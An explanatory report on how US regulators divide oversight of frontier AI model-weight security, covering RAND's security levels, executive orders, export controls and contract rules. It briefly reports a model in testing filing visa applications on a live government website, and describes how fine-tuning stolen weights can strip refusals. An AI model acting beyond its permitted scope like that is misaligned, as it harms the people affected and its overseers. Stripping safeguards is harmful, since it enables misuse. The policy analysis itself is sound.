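# How security oversight of dangerous AI model weights is divided among regulators

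## Model weights, security levels and ways to divide oversight

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They hold nearly all of the model's abilities, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Some recent models can help with serious cyberattacks, and several developers could not rule out that theirs would help a novice make a biological weapon. Governments have therefore begun to decide who must guard the weights and how well, but their rules are inconsistent. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the duty to protect a copy can depend on which organisation stores it, who buys the model and where the copy is, even if a theft would be equally dangerous in each case.

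Weight security is the set of measures that protect a model's weights from theft, leaks and tampering. It is separate from testing how a model behaves, since a model can do well on every such test and still be stored on a poorly guarded server. Holders of the weights include the developer that trained the model and the cloud companies, contractors and universities that store a copy.

### What a thief gets

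*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research nonprofit RAND (2024), explains why a model's weights are worth more to a thief than the rest of a developer's property. Training requires large amounts of data, considerable expertise and, for OpenAI's GPT-4, an estimated thousands of processor-years. It reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of this, but still needs the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that generating text costs less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

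A thief who copies the weights also escapes many of the safeguards. The developer of a closed model, meaning one whose weights stay private, can monitor requests and push a fix to every user at once, but can't do either for a stolen copy. Other safeguards are often in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and retraining on harmful examples can disable the refusals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts guided. Developers are trying to make models resist such tampering, with uncertain results.

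Older security rules were developed for physical things such as drums of chemicals, where a stock check will reveal a theft. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the holder has to notice the copying while it happens. The size of frontier weights helps most, because they run to terabytes and limiting how fast data leaves the building gives the holder more time to notice. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the thief can copy it again. Hosting sites can take down a public copy, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved.

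Several holders can also have the same asset at once, which is hardly possible with a drum of chemicals. RAND listed extra, less secure copies among the ways to steal weights, and warned that one such copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose holder *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of losing its copy in a given year, and that the losses are independent. The chance that at least one copy gets out is

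1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If one holder has a 1% risk and another has a 20% risk (invented figures), the combined risk is 20.8%. Cutting the careful holder's risk tenfold lowers the total only to 20.1%, while bringing the careless holder's risk down to 1% lowers it to 2%.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That finding is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. State-grade intruders also typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds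 them.

### RAND's five security levels

Most of the field uses a scale from that same RAND report to describe how secure weights are, and against whom. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They then scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. The scores vary widely between classes. For example, RAND (2024) said in its press notice for the report that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. The scale has one security level (SL) for each class of attacker, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

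| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | Standard commercial security products, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, two independent layers of security |
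| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

Confidence in the scale is lower for the higher levels. RAND defined an SL4 system as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND also presented the levels as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and did not say which models need which level. A legislature that wrote "SL4" into a statute would have to define compliance and decide which models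 must meet that level.

Part of that work now exists for SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 specific controls for reaching the level. They address 31 high-feasibility lines of attack and are designed so that an organisation can put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies generally secure their own systems with controls from the same catalogue, as MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* explains, so officials and auditors would be working from a familiar list. RAND's controls are still a proposal, and publication alone does not oblige anyone to follow them.

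Views of SL5 have also changed. In 2024 RAND considered it "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology, but only to run finished models, and only with limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly controlled physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A separate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on RAND's levels, the NIST catalogue and US rules for classified facilities.

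### The levels developers have reached

Nobody outside the AI companies can say with confidence how secure their model weights are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best third-party assessments lack independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information, which is standard in older industries. The information available to outsiders is a mix of company claims and informed guesses.

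Estimates of the leading companies' security levels are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at broadly SL3 and notes that a few measures at Anthropic approach SL4, such as limits on outgoing bandwidth, though these are enforced through network settings rather than the hardware SL4 calls for. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Companies' own claims are harder to use. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, records that Google DeepMind claims SL2 and Elon Musk's xAI claims enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor", both without justification. The post's author finds Google DeepMind's claim credible and xAI's very implausible.

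Even a detailed commitment can be hard to place on RAND's scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is a level in the company's own safety policy. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the standard as covering criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but doubts that it holds against spies at large cloud providers such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the amended ASL-3 sat somewhat below it, despite the shared number. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later version of the policy restored insider threats and recommended SL4 for the industry. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists theft of its models among the areas where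 preparedness must improve "quickly and dramatically".

The companies also differ in their security goals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds that weight security is a common component. Other developers have made no public security commitments. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends SL2 for models that give real help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that can do AI research with essentially no human involvement. The SL4 recommendation is conditional on the frontier AI field as a whole adopting that level. Strong security at one company does little to protect the public if its rivals leave similar models exposed.

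If the estimates are right, the best-protected weights are reasonably safe from criminals but exposed to a determined intelligence service. The estimates cover only developers. There are no good estimates, even rough ones, for cloud hosts, contractors and universities, and one incident suggests that this matters. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. The group gained use of the model, which falls well short of taking its weights.

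### Sector, hazard or entity

A legislature that imposes a security duty has to say who owes it. It can select holders by their line of business, by how dangerous the things they hold are, or by features of the company.

Sector-based regulation assigns oversight by industry or activity, with a separate regulator for each sector. For example, US security rules for patient records apply to hospitals and health insurers because of the business they are in. RAND has studied compliance regimes in health care and other high-risk sectors, including nuclear and chemicals, for lessons on AI developers. Hazard-based regulation instead imposes duties on whoever holds a dangerous asset. A hazard-based rule might require every laboratory with smallpox virus to meet the same containment standard, whether it belongs to a university or an army.

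Entity-based regulation covers companies based on characteristics such as revenue or research budget. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a policy framework with a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. The argument for such rules is that a regulator should oversee a developer's conduct as a whole instead of one model at a time. For weight security, their weakness is that they can miss small holders, such as a contractor that has a full copy of a dangerous model but spends almost nothing on AI research.

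Sector rules have a different weakness, which is that a model can be dangerous before any industry uses it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential early white paper, argued that governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose models directly, because dangerous capabilities can appear in them unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and the models can spread quickly. Developers also offer these models through what the paper calls "sector-agnostic platforms", such as chatbots and programming interfaces, so one model ends up in products across many industries. A medical regulator can inspect a diagnostic tool built on the model, but the model's ability to help design a weapon is not specific to any industry, and it exists on the developer's servers before any hospital or bank has bought anything. If someone steals the weights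 at that stage, they have a dangerous model that no sector regulator had reason to examine.

This is a good argument that sector rules are not enough, but it does not show that sector regulators should give up their role or that one agency should do the whole job. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow but dangerous models, such as one that searches for toxic compounds, to more targeted rules. They also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which had a stake in the outcome.

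Dividing oversight can create overlaps and gaps. In an overlap, two or more regulators have authority over the same holder and the same risk. For example, a developer might have to prove the same access controls to a defence customer and to a civilian regulator, on different forms. In a gap, no regulator has authority over a holder of a hazardous asset, as would happen if every rule applied only to developers and a university kept a copy. Overlaps mostly waste money and time, though conflicting demands can also weaken security. A gap undermines the protection of every copy, because thieves can choose which holder to steal from.

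### Compute as a stand-in for hazard

Hazard-based rules need a measure of hazard, and regulators do not have a good one. Many proposals instead use a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This is appealing because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous. They said the scope should later include other features, because better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance.

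Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's risk. The compute needed to reach a given capability tends to fall, which is why Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Some specialised biological models are small enough to fall below the usual compute thresholds. Two versions of one model can also pose very different risks despite using nearly the same training compute, so a FLOP count can hardly distinguish them. Developers keep internal copies without the usual refusals, and sometimes copies with extra training on hazardous biology, to test how harmful misuse could be. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that such copies should get stronger protection than the public version.

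The hazard also depends on which other models are available, because stealing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is free to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. The harm that a model's theft would add can therefore shrink within months, even though the compute used to train it stays the same.

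A fair test of any division of oversight is whether two holders of equally hazardous weights owe the same protection. The test is simplest when both hold copies of the same file, for example in a developer's data centre and a contractor's. The hazard is then identical, so any difference in duty must come from the holder, the buyer or the location. If the models differ, someone must first judge that they are about equally dangerous, and people will dispute that judgement. The test should compare the attackers that each holder must stop by law, rather than the measures each must take, because a copy on an isolated network and a copy that serves millions of users online need different controls to keep out the same intruder.

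## The US executive branch: release reviews and contract rules

Without passing a new law, the US government can influence how developers handle dangerous models in two main ways. It can invite them to submit models for review before release, and it can put security conditions in its contracts to buy their products. The reviews are voluntary and seem to involve little weight security. The contract rules are binding and detailed, but they mostly protect the government's own information, so they may not cover a developer's main copy of its weights.

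### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its aims, but many of its instructions concern defending government networks and fixing software flaws. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) share the work on AI models and must consult several other bodies.

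| Body | Usual job | Role under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Public finances and the financial system | Leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair; helps design the model benchmark and the review framework |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Electronic intelligence and the defence of national security systems | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director decides which models are covered |
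| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Security of civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure | Helps design the benchmark and framework; issues binding directives to civilian agencies |
| NIST | Technical standards | Advises on the benchmark and framework |
| National Cyber Director | White House adviser on cyber policy | Advises on all of the above, including the NSA director's decisions |

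A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the NSA director decides that it has reached a threshold on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies build the benchmark and choose the threshold. This test is more closely tied to the hazard than a compute threshold, because it measures what the model can do. But the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer that does not take part in the process may never learn whether its model would be covered.

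Developers that take part can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of a partner. This limited release may come well before the public one.

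All of this is optional. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing a model. That clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The same administration has used compulsion elsewhere, in the Commerce Department's export-control order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

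The order does not require any developer to secure its weights. Its closest provision makes the reviews subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. These requirements cover the access that a developer gives the government, but not the copies on the developer's own servers or at a cloud host. The order does not specify a security level or which attackers the requirements should stop. It also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who stole weights with ordinary hacking tools would break the same computer-fraud law, but would not be part of that priority.

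Reviews could add to the risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. If officials received a full copy of the weights, another organization would hold them, and the chance of a leak would rise.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion document that Trump issued three days after the order, comes closer to addressing the security of model weights. It directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Such help could matter a great deal against foreign intelligence services, whose methods the NSA knows far better than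 any company does, but developers can turn it down.

Only cyber hazards count towards the order's designation. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, even if its theft would be very dangerous.

### The August framework

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to companies at the White House the next day. It still had not published the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so most of what is known about its contents comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

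Those people told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the framework includes some security measures. During the 30-day review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. If the account is right, these are the framework's only protections for model weights. They are hard to place on RAND's scale, because access logs are part of SL1 and nobody has reported what "high-security" means. They would also last a month at most. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review would not protect weights from theft between the end of training and submission.

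Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the limits on employee access seem to restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which many earlier proposals had neglected. The limits would also reduce the number of insiders who could steal the weights, though only until the review ended.

Under the leaked definition, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. According to Axios, the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, but the order provides only for a cyber benchmark, so it is unclear how officials would establish any other risk.

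"State-of-the-art" is a bigger problem for consistency, because it depends on how a model compares with its rivals. A dangerous model might drop out of the framework when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is no less dangerous. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software, as Semafor reported. Axios also heard that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. Focusing on the leading models makes sense for giving the government early warning of new capabilities, but less sense for deciding which weights to protect, since a thief may prefer a slightly weaker model on a poorly guarded server.

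Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are outside the framework. Nolan points out that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to the best American models. Some open-source developers want to be included because customers might otherwise favour closed models that appear to have government approval. Others think the exclusion could help companies that are trying to catch up, because they will face fewer demands.

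The security argument for including open-weight models in the framework is that weights can't be guarded once they are published, so a review before release is the last chance to find out that a model is too dangerous to publish. The framework reportedly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, but that is compatible with reviewing them beforehand. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told industry in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

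But an extension would not do much about Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other tools the administration has considered for their models, including a Commerce Department trade blacklist and an order making US companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that only the companies know what is in the rulebook. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, argued that the job belongs in a civilian agency. The commentary in Semafor is less critical, arguing that the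 science of AI safety is too immature for a real approval process and that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it has good reason to keep private. This is a reasonable defence of a secret benchmark but a much weaker defence of secret security requirements, because a developer can't prepare to meet a standard it has never seen.

### The Super Intelligence Force and breach notices

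In October, attention moved from reviewing models to reporting incidents. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which the administration now officially calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Defense Department's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

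The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due in February 2027. It will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The task force commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The study will include biological hazards, which the June order's benchmark does not cover.

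The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. A theft of weights would presumably count as a breach. The task force has talked as though this duty already existed. After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

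Michael is now designing the reporting system, and Clayton has cited the visa incident as a reason to consider making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). In the meantime, NIST, the NSA and CISA have published voluntary incident practices for companies.

By November the administration was leaning towards incentives. According to a Bloomberg account in the Egyptian newspaper *Shorouk News*, task force officials recommended that agencies limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that AI companies often disclosed this year's incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them, which may explain why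 officials wanted to change the incentives. It also says that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

Protection from liability may well bring in more reports, but it also removes one of the few consequences of poor security. A notice rule is also limited because a company can only report a theft of weights it has noticed. Intruders with state-level skills are good at copying files undetected, so notices would work best for thefts by less serious attackers.

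The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and others. Prosecution may deter some thieves, but a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely ever to appear in an American court. Prosecution also imposes no duty on the companies that thieves target.

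### The accord and the FTC

Six companies have promised more than the June order calls for. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies are to monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, prevent them from hacking other systems, and have an internal team and an independent external auditor check that these measures work. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance.

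According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met the task force on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a first board committee review by the same date.

The accord covers more hazards than the order, but its controls address what a model does. The known commitments would catch a model breaking out of a test environment but might miss a person copying its weights. An auditor with access to internal records could easily check weight security too, if the companies included it in the audit. Few companies have signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest clouds, have not, although Clayton has said that more companies may join.

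The accord, which Trump has called "morally binding", has no legal force of its own but may gain some indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court hearing a negligence claim after a theft of model weights might then ask why the developer had done less than its rivals.

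The FTC could enforce developers' security promises sooner. Days after the signing, the agency took steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to *Shorouk News*. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency has long used it against companies whose data security was worse than they claimed. It could use the same reasoning against a developer that advertised a security level it had not reached.

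If the FTC took that route, developers would have an incentive to promise less about their security. The FTC could most easily pursue those with detailed public commitments, for deception, but would have to make the harder claim that security was unfair to consumers against those that had promised nothing. The act also generally excludes non-profit organisations, so it would not cover most universities with a copy of a dangerous model.

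### Rules that follow the customer

Companies that sell to the government face much stricter rules, which are enforceable and often specific. These rules apply because of who the customer is and what information the work involves.

The most demanding contract rules are those of the National Industrial Security Program, which covers companies that need classified information for government work. Such a company must obtain a facility clearance, use cleared staff, run a programme against insider threats and report security problems. A Defense Department agency checks that most contractors comply. A company can't apply for a clearance on its own, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A developer that wanted this scrutiny for its weights could therefore get it only if it did classified work.

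The program also protects only classified information, not dangerous files in general. If a developer installs a model on a classified government network, that copy gets the network's protections, including isolated machines and cleared administrators. The commercial copy has the same weights and would be equally useful to a thief, but it gets only the security the developer has chosen.

Unclassified defence work has its own rule, clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which sets the Defense Department's contract terms. Contractors that handle "covered defense information", meaning sensitive but unclassified material connected with a contract, must follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171. The version the department applies has 110 requirements, including some on access control, logging and encryption. Contractors must report a cyber incident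 to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, save images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and pass these duties on to subcontractors that handle the information. The department has also begun to require assessments of whether contractors comply.

Whether the clause protects weights depends on the contract. A model that a developer builds for the Army may well be covered defense information. A general-purpose model that the developer trained earlier with its own money usually would not be, even if the Army uses it every day. Contracts purely for off-the-shelf commercial products don't need the clause. The 110 requirements also leave a gap in protection against advanced persistent threats, NIST's term for skilled and well-funded intruders such as state-backed groups. NIST published a separate set of enhanced requirements for these threats, but most contractors do not have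 to meet them.

Federal agencies use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to authorise cloud services. An outside assessor tests the service against controls from the same NIST catalogue that RAND used for its SL3 list, and the provider must keep monitoring it afterwards. The level is low, moderate or high, depending on how much harm a breach of the *agency's* data would do. A very dangerous model could therefore run at a lower level if the agency used it only to summarise public documents. The authorisation also covers only the service that the government uses, which can exclude the cluster where the developer trained the model.

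Under the contract rules, a developer's security duties depend on its contracts and on which systems hold the model, not on how much harm a thief could do with it. Suppose two developers have trained equally dangerous models, and only one has adapted its model for a defence contract that includes the DFARS clause. That developer must apply the 110 requirements to the systems it uses for the contract, report incidents there within three days and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. The other developer has none of these duties under federal procurement law. The first developer may also have none for its original model if it keeps that copy on separate systems.

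Congress has started to address this for defence purchases. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to build that framework into procurement rules. The framework must take into account risks including theft and tampering, and the section's definition of covered AI includes a model's weights. This extends the focus from protecting the government's data to protecting the model. However, the section instructs the department, so contractors have no new obligations until the requirements appear in their contracts. Developers that do not sell to the department would still be exempt.

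Other purchasing rules may follow. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that White House officials were working in May on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. RAND has suggested a federal-use authorisation for AI developers themselves. Companies accept purchasing rules in exchange for business, so the rules can be quick to introduce but are weakest for developers that don't need the government's money. A company that finds the security too expensive can decline to bid.

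### Existing powers and the lost reporting duty

The executive branch would need an existing statute that gives it the power to bind every developer. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has analysed several candidates, including the Defense Production Act, export-control law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, all of which were written for other purposes. Export controls can restrict who receives weights abroad, or which foreign nationals receive them at home, but they don't directly set a standard for storing them. The emergency powers act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from outside the country, and its powers concern dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It would suit a ban on selling weights to a hostile state better than a rule about how a domestic developer secures them.

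The Defense Production Act is the most promising law for gathering information. It lets the government require companies to answer questions so it can assess whether American industry can support national defence. Using the act to dictate security measures would be harder to justify, particularly because the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a major new power. Much of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent regime.

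President Biden used the act in this more modest way. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Until a fuller definition was set, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which was meant to catch small but hazardous biological models.

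Biden's order required companies to report on the security of their model weights but set no minimum, so a company could comply by reporting that its security was poor. Still, the reports would have given officials a list of who held dangerous weights and how well they were guarded, which nobody outside the companies has today. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but did not finish it before the administration changed. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in his 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, but the duty to report on weight security is not among them.

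## US export controls: the 2025 weights rule and the 2026 Claude Fable 5 order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sensitive goods and technologies may be exported and to whom. Commerce has used its export powers on frontier models twice. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, but the next administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and lifted the order 18 days later. Both measures were compulsory, unlike the release reviews, but neither required developers to protect the copies they kept in the United States.

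### From chips to weights

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal limits on the goods, services and information that cross the border. BIS gets most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it list sensitive items and require licences to send them abroad. Its regulations also cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, this counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

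In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, to stop military and intelligence services there from developing advanced AI. It tightened those controls over the next two years. But a rival that obtains finished weights doesn't need the chips that trained them, so the bureau's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added weights to the controls. The *Framework* warned that a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent access to everything the model can do.

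BIS had a licensing system for technology that foreign governments might want and long experience vetting foreign buyers, but it was not designed to oversee security at AI companies. Its experience with data centre security was much shorter. It had opened a programme only in October 2024 to let approved foreign data centres import chips more easily if they met security conditions.

### Classification 4E091

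The 2025 rule added Export Control Classification Number 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The total included operations used for later fine-tuning but not those used to collect the training data. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose this threshold because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

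Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 18 close partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, and denial for all other countries. Under an exception, companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could send copies without a licence, even to most non-partner countries, but not to Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

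To use the exception, the exporter first had to ensure that the facility storing the weights met baseline requirements for protecting chips and data, as well as AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel standards, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Unlike the federal contract rules, these conditions were meant to protect the weights themselves, whether or not the government was a customer, but they applied only to exported copies.

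The rule also applied to some holders that had never dealt with BIS over weights. A foreign developer that had trained a model on chips subject to US controls might need US permission to move it. BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers headquartered outside the partner countries. Before helping such a customer train a covered model, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, because it might otherwise be aiding a violation.

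Published weights were exempt. Developers could also train a published model further without making it subject to controls, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. BIS meant this to exempt less capable closed models, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them when a better model was free to download. But the exemption depended on compute, so a weak model trained with more than that amount was still controlled.

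That last exemption made the rule match the real hazard better than a fixed compute threshold would have, because it considered what a theft would add to what was already public. It also gave foreign developers some influence over American controls. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model better than most American ones, the threshold could have risen and many American models could have become exempt.

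### The rule's status after May 2025

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions for storing weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, Commerce said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and announced that it was rescinding it, so no company ever had to meet the storage conditions.

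The press release did not itself repeal the rule, but Commerce said a formal notice would follow and told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime. In practice, 4E091 has had no force since then. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, and Commerce seems to as well, since it relied on other provisions when it acted against Anthropic a year later.

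### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview before release, in the month the voluntary reviews began, and had worked with officials to reduce the risks. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

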